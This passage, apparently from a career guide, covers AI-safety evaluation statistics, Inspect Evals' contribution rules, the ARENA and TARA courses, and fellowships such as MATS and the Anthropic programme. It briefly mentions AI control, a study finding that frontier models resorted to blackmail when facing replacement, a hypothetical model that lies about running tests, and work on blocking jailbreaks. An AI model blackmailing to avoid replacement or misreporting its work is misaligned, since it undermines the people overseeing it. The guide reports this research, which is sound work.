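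A newcomer who reports only "70% against 66%" therefore presents a gap as a ranking without showing that it is larger than the noise, and leaves out the question-by-question results that could show whether it is. If A alone had been right on 90 questions and B alone on 74, the scores would still be 70% and 66%, but the paired interval would be 4 ± 6.3 points, which is little evidence that A is better.

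Leaderboards make this worse because they compare many pairs of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 95% level by chance. Neither interval accounts for the effect of the prompt, either. Abbas and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompt for consistency, but acknowledged that a prompt can suit one model better than another.

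The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the volunteers' 5% rule. If the original paper reports 70% on a 400-question benchmark and a volunteer tests a port on 20% of it, or 80 questions, the standard error is about 5 points. If the rule means 5 percentage points, a faithful port would fail by chance roughly three times in ten, and a faulty one could also pass by chance. Abbas and colleagues accept that subsets add noise, but with samples this small, the noise is about as large as the errors the check is meant to catch.

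Running the same questions several times helps up to a point. Models often give different answers to the same question, so Abbas and colleagues recommend a trial of 100 random questions, ten times each, followed by a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic. Choose the number of repeats, K, so that

average variance within a question / K ≪ variance between questions

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". As an invented example, let the variance be 0.10 within questions and 0.11 between them. On 400 questions, one run gives a standard error of √((0.11 + 0.10)/400), or 2.3 points. Five runs bring it down to 1.8, and ten to 1.7. No number of repeats will get it below about 1.66, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 400 questions. After five runs the money is better spent on more questions. In 2026 UK AISI released a tool, optstop, that automates part of this decision by continuing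 where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise enough.

### How Inspect Evals closed to strangers

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. It had grown from a handful of examples to more than 120 implementations, and its maintainers wrote in *About the Register* that they could not sustain quality and compatibility in a single package. They described two conflicts. Evaluations need fixed versions of the libraries they depend on, or their results drift, but the versions clash when evaluations in the same package require different ones. Users also want reliable tests, but the checks that would guarantee reliability were too much to demand of every contributor.

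Inspect Evals now uses a register. Authors keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to one exact version of it. According to the project, automated checks confirm that the repository is public, that the version exists and that the name isn't already in use. Claude then reviews whether the code defines a runnable task, whether the description matches it, and whether it does anything malicious, such as stealing credentials. Evaluations no longer have to meet the project's guidelines on validity and scoring to be listed. A listing is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a merged contribution was in 2025, because it shows that the code probably runs but gives little indication of whether the test measures anything worthwhile.

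Anyone who publishes a test should also think about who will use it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that developers can use evaluation tools to make a model better at something harmful. This is a bigger concern for a test of whether models can find security holes than for a test of whether they admit their mistakes, where it matters little.

After the May change, anyone could still submit bug fixes. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asked contributors to open an issue first, write unit tests and run the evaluation from start to finish on a few samples. The maintainers encouraged the use of coding agents, as long as a person reviewed and tested the code and wrote any replies to human reviewers themselves.

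By 25 September 2026 that route had closed too. A notice on the release page, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), restricts pull requests to pre-approved contributors, and the same notice was on UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November. It doesn't explain the restriction or how to get approval, although the maintainers, now at a London nonprofit called Generality Labs, invite expressions of interest. The explanation they gave in May covers only new evaluations, not bug fixes. They have not attributed the restriction to an influx of AI-written code.

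An outsider can still report faults. The maintainers ask reporters to open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate the problem, so they can judge its cause and severity. Doing this well takes skill. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that in 15 of the failures its first command returned "command not found" because the container lacked a standard program. The scorer has counted 15 broken tests as failures by the model. A useful report would identify those samples, include the logs and show what happens when the missing program is installed. This diagnosis is much of the work of a bug fix, and arguably the harder part, but it leaves no merged code to show an employer.

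### Inspect, its add-ons, hackathons and bounties

Inspect is a separate project from Inspect Evals, with its own maintainers. It had over 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. These totals are cumulative, and the early contributors included staff of AI companies and other government institutes, so the totals don't show how easily an unknown engineer can get code accepted now. The project is active, and according to UK AISI, a release on 31 October 2026 included fixes for file permissions in sandboxes and for a flaw that let agents' commands go unrecorded in the transcript. The standard for contributions is higher than it was for porting a benchmark, because a mistake in the framework can affect every test that runs on it. In a grant application on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, one contributor proposed to work on Inspect full time for three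 months.

Add-ons are probably the easier place to start. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists packages that provide new kinds of sandbox, analyse transcripts or manage large runs. Meridian Labs, METR and UK AISI maintain many of them, but several belong to individuals. Jason Gwartz, for instance, has one that runs sandboxes on various kinds of virtual machine and another that loads the prices of the models under test. Engineers can write an add-on without anyone's permission, and the problems are familiar to those who have worked on infrastructure. Some maintainers also want help with existing packages. Inspect WandB connects Inspect to a popular service for tracking experiments, and its maintainers describe it as a young project and welcome features and bug fixes from outsiders.

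Hackathons require less commitment. Small teams build something over a day or a weekend and present it, which is long enough to write a dataset, a solver and a scorer in Inspect and run them on a couple of models. It is rarely long enough to read the transcripts properly, repeat the runs or check the result against a reference. A hackathon is a quick way for engineers to find out whether they enjoy the work and to meet people who do it. The project is much stronger evidence of ability if an engineer spends the following weeks fixing it.

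Evaluation bounties pay outsiders for tests that an organisation wants. The institute launched one in November 2024 for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it act). A bounty rewards a finished result, so it suits someone who already knows what a good evaluation looks like, whereas the 2025 cohorts taught people that. It is worth checking that a bounty is still open before building anything for it.

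## Courses and bootcamps

Writing a good evaluation takes some knowledge of how language models work and how companies train them, which most software engineers have never needed. The best-documented place to learn this is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four-to-five-week bootcamp at LISA, a London office that several AI safety organisations share. Applicants don't need research experience, but they must code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

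### The syllabus

The first week is an optional review of neural networks and PyTorch, the Python library that most researchers use to build them. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training runs it on examples, computes a loss L (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) and moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

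The learning rate η sets the step size. Students also cover backpropagation that week, which finds the derivatives for all the weights in one backward pass. Only two participants in the summer 2026 course skipped that week.

The second week covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Students build one and then learn to study how it works internally. They might train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a statement is true. They also repeat a well-known study of how GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, identifies who is receiving something in a sentence.

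Reinforcement learning comes third. In ordinary training every example has a right answer, but here the model acts and gets only a score. The basic method makes an action a in situation s more likely in proportion to the reward R that followed:

change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to that action. Students start with simple simulated environments and move on to language models, where the reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Daniel Ziegler spent about six weeks on this subject in 2018. ARENA allows one.

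The fourth week covers evaluations. Students write a multiple-choice benchmark, run it in Inspect and build agents. They can also try AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its overseers. This week needs the least machine learning, so it is probably the easiest for a software engineer.

In the last week, students choose a paper, try to reproduce its results and extend them if there is time. This project is the only part of the course where they have to break the work into steps themselves. In the earlier exercises, someone else has already done that. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how an exercise writer first replicates a piece of research, often in one intense weekend, then divides the code into pieces that each test a single idea.

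### Building GPT-2

Early in the transformer week, students write the smallest version of GPT-2 from basic operations. LP, in *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, published an annotated version after working through the exercise alone. A sentence of ten tokens goes through these steps:

1. A table with 50,257 rows, one for each token the model knows, turns every token into 768 numbers. A second table adds 768 numbers for the token's position. The result is a 10 × 768 grid, and each later step reads the grid and adds to it.
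2. Twelve attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all 64 numbers long. It compares every query with every key, which gives a 10 × 10 grid of scores, and blocks the scores for later tokens so that the model can't see the words it has to predict. It then turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the values.
3. A small network processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and compressing them again.
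4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 eleven more times, with different weights each time.
5. A last matrix turns each token's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2, which in mathematical form is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

Q, K and V are the grids of queries, keys and values. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

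LP recommends following the sizes of the grids from step to step. This is good advice because a wrong size usually stops the program with an error, but it misses mistakes that leave the sizes unchanged. In LP's own notes, for example, the code correctly divides by √64 before the softmax, while the formula in the text divides afterwards. Both versions produce a grid of the same size, so the program runs either way. If a token's scores for two words are 8 and 0, dividing first gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing afterwards gives 0.125 and 0.00004, which no longer add up to 1 and give the second word almost no weight.

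Similar mistakes are easy to make in the step that blocks later tokens. If the block starts one position too early, the first token can't attend to itself, and its weights come out as "not a number". If the student forgets the block, training appears to go very well because the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

Engineers can check their own GPT-2 implementation by feeding the same input to the real GPT-2 and comparing the numbers after every component, as the portfolio project *GPT-2 From Scratch* does. They already know how to test against a trusted reference. According to *Build GPT2*, the listing for a not-for-profit event built around this exercise, preparation takes an estimated eight hours and participants won't need to rent a GPU.

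### Who got in

ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. The application form took about 90 minutes, and those who got further took a coding test and then had an online interview. Decisions came about five weeks after the application deadline and six weeks before the course.

The report on the course gives the number of offers as 30 in its summary and 35 in the body. The second figure fits better, because eight of the 35 couldn't attend and 27 people started. With 35 offers, one applicant in 16 got one; with 30, one in 19 did. For ARENA 6.0, two courses earlier, about one applicant in nine got an offer.

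The table compares this cohort with the two before it, using the reports on ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0. Participants rated their own skill out of 10 before and after the course.

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Working as software engineers on arrival | 6 | 7 | 1 |
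| Over a year as a professional software engineer | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn it alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

In early 2026, software engineers changing careers made up a large share of the course's participants. By the summer, only one participant was working as a software engineer when they joined, while eight were doctoral students and another eight came from AI safety jobs, independent research or fellowships. Six participants had a confirmed safety job before the course began.

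That number probably exaggerates the change. Four participants had more than a year of professional software experience, so at least three of them had left that work before they arrived. A fall from seven to four in groups this small could easily be chance. ARENA doesn't break down its applicants by occupation, so it is impossible to tell whether fewer engineers applied or fewer were accepted.

ARENA remained open to some outsiders, and reports that many of the new academics came from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. But it says it is not a true entry-level programme. Besides technical skill, it looks for applicants with a solid understanding of how they could contribute to AI safety and how the course would help. An engineer who has already ported a benchmark or diagnosed a broken evaluation would be able to explain this better than one who has only read about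 the risks.

### What the self-ratings can show

Participants in all three cohorts thought they had learned a lot, and they probably had. The size of the gains is much less certain, because people's standards change as they learn. An engineer might rate herself 4 in interpretability before the course and 6 after it, but by then realise she had started at 2. The survey would record a gain of two points, although she would now say she had gained four. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 raised this problem.

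Self-ratings can also overstate gains if participants rate themselves too low at the start. At the end of ARENA 8.0, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and only two thought they had been too high. In ARENA 7.0, the three answers were about equally common.

Enjoying the course may also lead participants to give themselves higher marks. The 7.0 cohort enjoyed it most, at 9.7 out of 10, and gave itself the highest final marks in all three subjects. But it may instead have learned more, since it also started with higher marks in two of them.

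Questions about specific tasks are more informative. In the 8.0 cohort, confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, while confidence in the subject as a whole rose from 3.0 to 6.0. Someone who built such an agent two weeks earlier has good reason to think they could do it again, though perhaps not in an unfamiliar codebase without the exercise's hints and tests.

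A large gain doesn't necessarily mean the course was better than studying alone. Evaluations had the largest gain of the three main subjects in 8.0, but participants estimated they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Some participants also found the evaluation exercises less polished and wanted more on baselines and statistical significance, which people need to compare two models properly.

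Participants estimated that the material from the four taught weeks, excluding the project, would have taken them a total of 9.6 weeks without the course, which makes the course about 2.4 times as fast. This comparison holds only if they would have finished the material without it. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than speed.

ARENA could easily run a better test of whether its course improves participants' skills. It already gives applicants a coding test, and it could give participants the same machine-learning task on the first and last days. It could also choose among borderline applicants by lottery and, a few months later, test both those it admitted and those it rejected. More than 500 people compete for about 30 places, so there must be plenty of borderline applicants.

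ARENA participants value personal connections as well as technical skills. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, the 6.0 cohort mentioned connections 14 times and skills 11 times, while the 8.0 cohort mentioned skills 18 times and connections 12 times. For someone who knows nobody in the field, meeting people over lunch at LISA may be as valuable as a week of lectures, but self-ratings of PyTorch skill don't measure that benefit.

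### Saturdays, online courses and self-study

ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but doesn't pay participants for their time. An employed engineer has to give up several weeks' pay or use a year's holiday, and parents may not be able to attend.

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, adapted the ARENA material for people in this position. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 full-day Saturdays from March to May 2025, with a remote teaching assistant. Until the project phase, participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions. That comes to roughly 140 hours, including lunch breaks.

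TARA admitted 21 of its 46 applicants on their written applications alone, and 19 finished. To discourage dropping out, it took a deposit of A$150 and returned A$165 to everyone who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The 90% completion rate is very good for a course that takes up three months of Saturdays, though the deposit and small groups make it hard to know how a larger version would do.

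TARA cost A$18,880 in total, or A$899 per participant. Each additional student would have cost about A$382 until the course needed a second teaching assistant. These figures are low partly because volunteers did the organising and the venues were free. The course also left out the reinforcement learning part of the ARENA curriculum, because the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace.

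TARA's participants estimated their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 estimated 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just finished a course they liked, but the estimates are consistent with the ARENA participant's remark about motivation.

BlueDot's online technical course is an earlier step. It introduces the field but doesn't provide hands-on training in reinforcement learning, evaluations or interpretability. ML4Good, which runs nine-day bootcamps, wants applicants to have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. For an engineer who isn't sure whether the subject interests them, a short online course makes more sense than a month in London.

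Self-study costs the least money. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, an outside developer's learning log, notes that all the exercises and solutions are public. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, added eight sets of exercises in February 2026, each taking one or two days. In one set, described in *New ARENA material*, students build a small version of Petri and reproduce some of its whistleblowing results. In another, they write their own attribution graphs, including the pruning, before they use the circuit-tracing library. The website has a planner that produces a daily timetable, and people who study alone can join a Slack group.

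The main cost is time. At ten hours a week, the 9.6 full-time weeks that participants estimated would take about nine months.

Coding agents have changed what is worth practising. ARENA used to advise students to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, because writing out the matrix operations was how they came to understand attention. *New ARENA material* leans towards using language models to go faster and completing only some exercises by hand. It argues that the course still offers tested code, explanations, context and practice in being sceptical. In one exercise, for example, students work out why an experiment failed.

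An agent can write a correct transformer in minutes, but a student who has never built one will have trouble noticing when the agent puts a square root in the wrong place. It is worth students' time to write attention by hand once, but they can leave the plotting code to the agent.

ARENA's taught course is still catching up with agentic coding, which was among the topics that the 8.0 cohort most often asked ARENA to add. In the announcement for the autumn 2026 course, ARENA still offered help with using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to learn faster.

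### Training people for the rest of the AI industry

Very little of the core syllabus is specific to safety. Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026), from a general course on language models, also has students write a transformer almost from scratch and start training it on a laptop. Companies use reinforcement learning from human preferences to improve commercial products. A course that teaches these skills could end up supplying engineers to the companies whose pace worries its funders.

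ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply to both AI safety and general AI development, so its first selection criterion is how likely an applicant is to go into safety instead of general development. It looks for applicants who care about the risks and can explain how they would contribute. It also advertises narrowly, on 80,000 Hours' job board, in AI safety channels and through its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about the field.

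The screening puts outsiders at a disadvantage. An excellent engineer who has never looked at those channels may not hear about the course, while someone from an effective-altruist group probably will and will also know how to talk about the risks. Interviewers can more easily judge whether an applicant's plan is well informed than whether it is sincere.

The danger is probably small at this scale. ARENA trains fewer than 100 people a year, and anyone who wants the skills for commercial work can get them from Stanford's course or many others. But if the skills are easy to get elsewhere, the case for ARENA's course is weaker, and much of its value must lie in the structure, the contacts and the choice of participants. That makes the screening central to the programme, and it needs a better check than ARENA's last-day survey, in which participants report their plans to the people who selected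 them for having such plans. In the survey for 8.0, 25 of the 26 participants had a safety job lined up, were seeking one or planned to seek one, and the other was heading for work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap.

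## How research fellowships work

In a research fellowship, a newcomer spends a few months on a question without a known answer, whereas the exercises in a course like ARENA have already been solved. A mentor who does such research professionally guides the work, and the organiser usually provides money, a desk and computing power. Fellows at MATS and Anthropic are not employees. MATS treats its stipend as a private grant, on which its fellows may owe tax.

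### Who chooses the project

MATS divides its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda, and a fellow's say in the project depends heavily on the stream. For the autumn 2026 cohort, mentors in one stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. In the stream run by the Alignment Research Center, a theory nonprofit, fellow and mentor pick a project together, and most fellows work on more than one. A biosecurity mentor lets fellows define their own project but tells them not to expect help debugging code.

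Anthropic researchers run their own stream within MATS, which begins with a pitch session where mentors present projects and fellows can present theirs too. Fellows then have about a week to try the ones they like before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it. The trial week is a good idea, particularly for engineers, because a competent programmer can often discover in a few days whether an exciting project depends on a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

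LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four write a paper, sets aside its whole first week for choosing projects. Participants criticise a handful of possible projects, say which they prefer and then join a team. An engineer with little research experience will probably get started faster if a mentor sets the direction, but will get less practice in judging which projects are worth pursuing.

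### How fellows and mentors are matched

LASR Labs and Anthropic admit people before matching them to projects. MATS matches applicants during admission. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, streams and applicants rank each other, and a final matching process then gives each successful applicant a single offer.

MATS doesn't name the algorithm there. The standard algorithm for such problems is deferred acceptance, and a version of it assigns new doctors to American hospitals. In an invented example, streams X and Y have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer X, and Chloe prefers Y. Stream X ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Chloe. Stream Y ranks Ana first, then Chloe, then Ben.

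1. Everyone applies to their first choice. X provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana, while Y provisionally keeps Chloe.
2. Ana applies to Y, which prefers her to Chloe and drops Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to X, which prefers Ben. She has no streams left, so she gets no offer.

Ben ends up with X and Ana with Y. Ana lost nothing by putting X first, because Y still took her after X turned her down. In this version of the algorithm, hiding their real preferences never helps an applicant. If MATS uses a different version, strategic ranking could occasionally help, but an applicant who can't see the mentors' rankings would have trouble knowing when.

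### A week in a fellowship

A MATS fellow works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and can expect to spend at least one hour a week, or 2.5% of that time, with the mentor. Some get less. *What I like about MATS and research management*, a blog post by a research manager, gives 30 minutes a week as the default. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center often get two or three hours a week with their mentors, and they spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

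Between meetings, mentors answer questions on Slack, usually within a day, and some comment on drafts. On some projects in the Anthropic stream, the fellows also meet briefly every day without the mentor. Fellows spend the rest of the week writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. This will suit engineers who can work for days without a specification. MATS advises people who want a structured curriculum or tightly scoped tasks to consider whether the programme is right for them.

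### What a research manager does

Most MATS fellows also meet a research manager every week. The manager usually leaves the scientific direction to the mentor and helps with nearly everything else. In *About my Job*, a former manager in the London office describes a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes, plus roughly an hour of follow-up per fellow. In the meeting, the manager and fellow discuss progress and well-being, plan experiments, set goals for the next week and work out what the fellow needs to ask the mentor. Afterwards, the manager might comment on a draft, arrange access to computing power or help with a job application.

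One manager found it hard to challenge fellows' plans. A manager who is too supportive early on can let a fellow spend weeks on uninformative experiments, and a mentor who sees the project for an hour a week may not catch the problem in time. The manager often didn't need to understand the research in depth, because asking about priorities and uncertainties was enough to get a fellow thinking. In other cases, the manager did little more than check progress each week.

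Experienced engineers who would rather support research than do it can also enter the field as research managers. The former London manager had studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. In an October 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager*, MATS asked for two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, people management or technical research. Candidates also need to know the basic ideas about catastrophic AI risk. The pay was $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. Some managers specialise in engineering, which includes helping fellows become better research engineers and building MATS's internal tools.

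### What is due, and how extensions work

MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the programme and present their work at a symposium at the end. Other programmes expect a finished product. LASR Labs requires each team to submit a paper, which is more realistic for a group than for one person because three or four people working for 12 weeks contribute 36 to 48 person-weeks. Anthropic aims for its fellows to produce a public output such as a paper, and over 65% of them so far have published something from their fellowship. OpenAI accepts a paper, benchmark or dataset.

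Twelve weeks is short for research, so most MATS fellows stay on. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers assess their work from the main programme double-blind, so fellows and reviewers don't know each other's identities. A selection committee is also involved, according to *Program Coordinator, Main Program*, a MATS job advertisement.

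About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, and MATS said in January 2026 that about 75% of all fellows continue. If the two figures describe similar cohorts, nearly everyone applies. MATS also estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time that fellows spend in the programme. The arithmetic works if most extensions last six months, or 26 weeks:

0.75 × 26 / (12 + 0.75 × 26) ≈ 0.62

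Most MATS fellows stay for nine months or more, so an engineer who takes three months' unpaid leave may want to plan beforehand for the offer of an extension. Fellows can spend the extension in Berkeley or London, or work remotely if their mentor supports it, but they have to run their project much more independently.

### What MATS pays

MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026, bringing the total to three a year. Its terms have changed with each cohort, so an amount is of little use without a date. The table combines the terms MATS announced for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027.

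| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–August | 28 September–4 December | 19 January–10 April |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 in total | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month ($19,200 in total) |
| Compute | $12,000 in total | $8,000 a month | up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others |

MATS covers travel, housing and meals in addition to the stipend. Its application page for the winter cohort listed a compute budget of $24,000. That equals three months at the $8,000 monthly limit for non-technical tracks, so fellows on technical tracks can probably spend more. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month during an extension.

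MATS planned its summer 2026 programme to be its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (*Summer 2026*). The programme now has seven tracks, or broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. Most engineers will look at Empirical and Systems Security.

Anyone aged 18 or over can apply to MATS, with or without experience in AI safety. But its ideal applicant for summer 2026 had done technical research before, generally at postgraduate level, and knew as much about the field as a graduate of BlueDot's course. A software engineer who has never done research is therefore eligible but not typical. MATS supports J-1 visas for foreigners coming to Berkeley but can't help with visas for London. It sometimes lets very strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week for proportionally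 less pay.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to begin in March 2025. The pilot lasted six months, was meant mainly for mid-career technical professionals, and aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. The programme now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows. Fellows need to be fluent in Python, but the programme still doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

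Anthropic's fellowship pays much more than MATS. In a 2026 posting, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada, plus about $15,000 a month for compute, but didn't promise housing. A fellow in the United States would earn about $67,000 in four months. Fellows must live in one of those countries during the programme and already have the right to work there, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. Engineers who need a visa can get one through MATS.

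The programme has also spread beyond safety and now has five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and society. Anthropic told applicants in January 2026 that fellows in the security workstream would look for ways to use AI to defend code and infrastructure, which makes it a natural choice for security engineers. The systems workstream may suit performance engineers just as well, but they may want to ask what the work is for. Possible reinforcement learning projects include some that serve safety and others that build training environments to make Claude more capable.

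Anthropic Fellows don't necessarily do safety research. Anthropic distinguishes between safety and security fellows, who get support from the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and fellows on capabilities projects, whom it supports directly. In mid-2026 both groups still applied through the same portal, and Anthropic considered candidates for every workstream by default. Someone changing careers to work on safety should say so when the application asks for workstream preferences, and check which projects are safety research when mentors pitch them.

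### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's programme is newer, and its first cohort is still at work. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. At nearly five months, it is the longest of the main programmes before any extension. Fellows get a monthly stipend, compute and a mentor, and can work remotely or at Constellation, in the same building as many of Anthropic's fellows. The programme's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. OpenAI says it values research ability, technical judgment and execution over credentials.

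OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its API, the paid service through which outside programs call its models, but they do not get access to internal systems. Anthropic is slightly less strict. Its fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs.

### What outsiders can and can't study

Fellows who work from outside a company can answer only some questions, but an API is enough to study how a released model behaves. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Security researchers can also do a lot from outside, because much of the world's code is public. Fellows on another project built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that run on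 a blockchain.

A fellow who wants to look inside a model or retrain it freely needs its weights, and so has to use an open-weight model. Circuit tracing uses such models, as did Nief and colleagues' subliminal-learning experiments on Qwen. The budget of $15,000 a month is enough for projects like these, but not for training a model that competes with the frontier. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the budget keeps about seven running day and night. A sweep of 60 small student models, at two GPU-hours each, would cost $360.

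Questions about a closed model's training or internals are harder for fellows to answer. Suppose a fellow finds that a released model lies about having run its tests. They can measure how often it lies and which instructions make it lie more. To find out when it learned to lie, they would need copies of the model saved at different points in training, along with the rewards it was getting at the time. They could train an open model to lie in a similar way and study that, but the lying might have a different cause in each model. Research on subliminal learning has faced the same limit. Nief and colleagues could vary the LoRA rank on Qwen, but outsiders can't do that with GPT-4.1.

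Safeguards are hard to judge from outside for another reason. As an invented example, a fellow builds a filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 requests of each kind, it raises 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, which looks excellent. Now suppose that in real use only one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A million requests would then include 100 dangerous ones:

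correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

More than 99% of the alarms would be false. Without the company's traffic, the fellow doesn't know how rare dangerous requests are, or whether the harmless requests in the test set resemble real ones. They can develop a promising method, but someone inside the company has to find out whether it is usable. One that proved usable was an Anthropic fellow's method for quickly blocking new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's own models.

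Working outside an AI company also has advantages. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model, and a fellow who has seen no company secrets should have less trouble publishing. For a newcomer who needs public evidence of their ability, these advantages may matter more than access to an unreleased model. But engineers who want to study how frontier models come to misbehave, or to make safeguards work at scale, will eventually need a job at an AI company.

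### Other programmes open to technical newcomers

Astra is the closest alternative to the company fellowships. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes it as five months in Berkeley, with about $15,000 a month for compute, help with visas and no requirement for previous safety work. Astra's listed mentors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they take part through their own companies' fellowships. Constellation runs Astra, handles applications for Anthropic and houses OpenAI's fellows, so anyone who applies to all three will deal with the same organisation each time.

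Pivotal and ERA offer shorter individual fellowships in England. Fellows have a mentor and a research manager, much as they do at MATS. Pivotal extends strong projects by up to six months and accepted about 90% of extension requests in its previous cohort. ERA offers its best fellows funded positions of six months or more.

People can keep their jobs while taking part in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) or AI Safety Camp. Both run online, and applicants choose from a list of projects. SPAR offered more than 130 in spring 2026. *Mentor*, a 2025 SPAR listing, described the scheme as a volunteer programme and required a midterm and a final report. At AI Safety Camp, project leads propose the topics and have to work on them for at least ten hours a week.

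| Programme | Terms for | Length | Hours | Place | Pay | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 2026 | 5 months | Full-time | Berkeley | $8,400 a month | No safety experience needed |
| LASR Labs | January–April 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | London | £15,000 in total | No safety experience needed, but wants machine-learning engineering |
| Pivotal | June–August 2026 | 9 weeks | Weekdays, in person | London | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Yes, from first-year undergraduates up |
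| ERA | January–March 2027 | 10 weeks | Full-time | Cambridge, UK | £10,000 in total | Any career stage |
| SPAR | February–May 2026 | 3 months | 5–40 a week | Remote | None | Yes, some without research experience |
| AI Safety Camp | January–April 2026 | 3 months | 10 a week | Online | None advertised | On some projects |

The stipends aren't directly comparable. ERA pays for lodging, while Pivotal contributes £2,000 towards housing for people who don't live in London. LASR Labs pays for food and flights but expects fellows to cover their living costs in London from the £15,000 stipend.

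The part-time programmes take ten hours a week for three months, or about 130 hours, roughly a quarter of a MATS fellowship. That is enough time for an engineer to replicate a result or build part of a tool, and to find out whether they like research before leaving their job. That schedule is still hard for someone with a demanding job and children, and a remote team that meets once a week has fewer chance conversations than people who share an office in Berkeley or London.

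Applicants to full-time programmes also need to plan several months ahead. For programmes starting in January 2027, MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026, ERA on 13 September and LASR Labs on 20 September. Anthropic's fellowship had a later deadline of 18 October.

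## How fellowships choose, and how well

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort (cohort 10). Its choices are unusually easy to examine because an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026), covers its applicant records for cohorts 6 to 10. The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and was meant to help plan the autumn selection.

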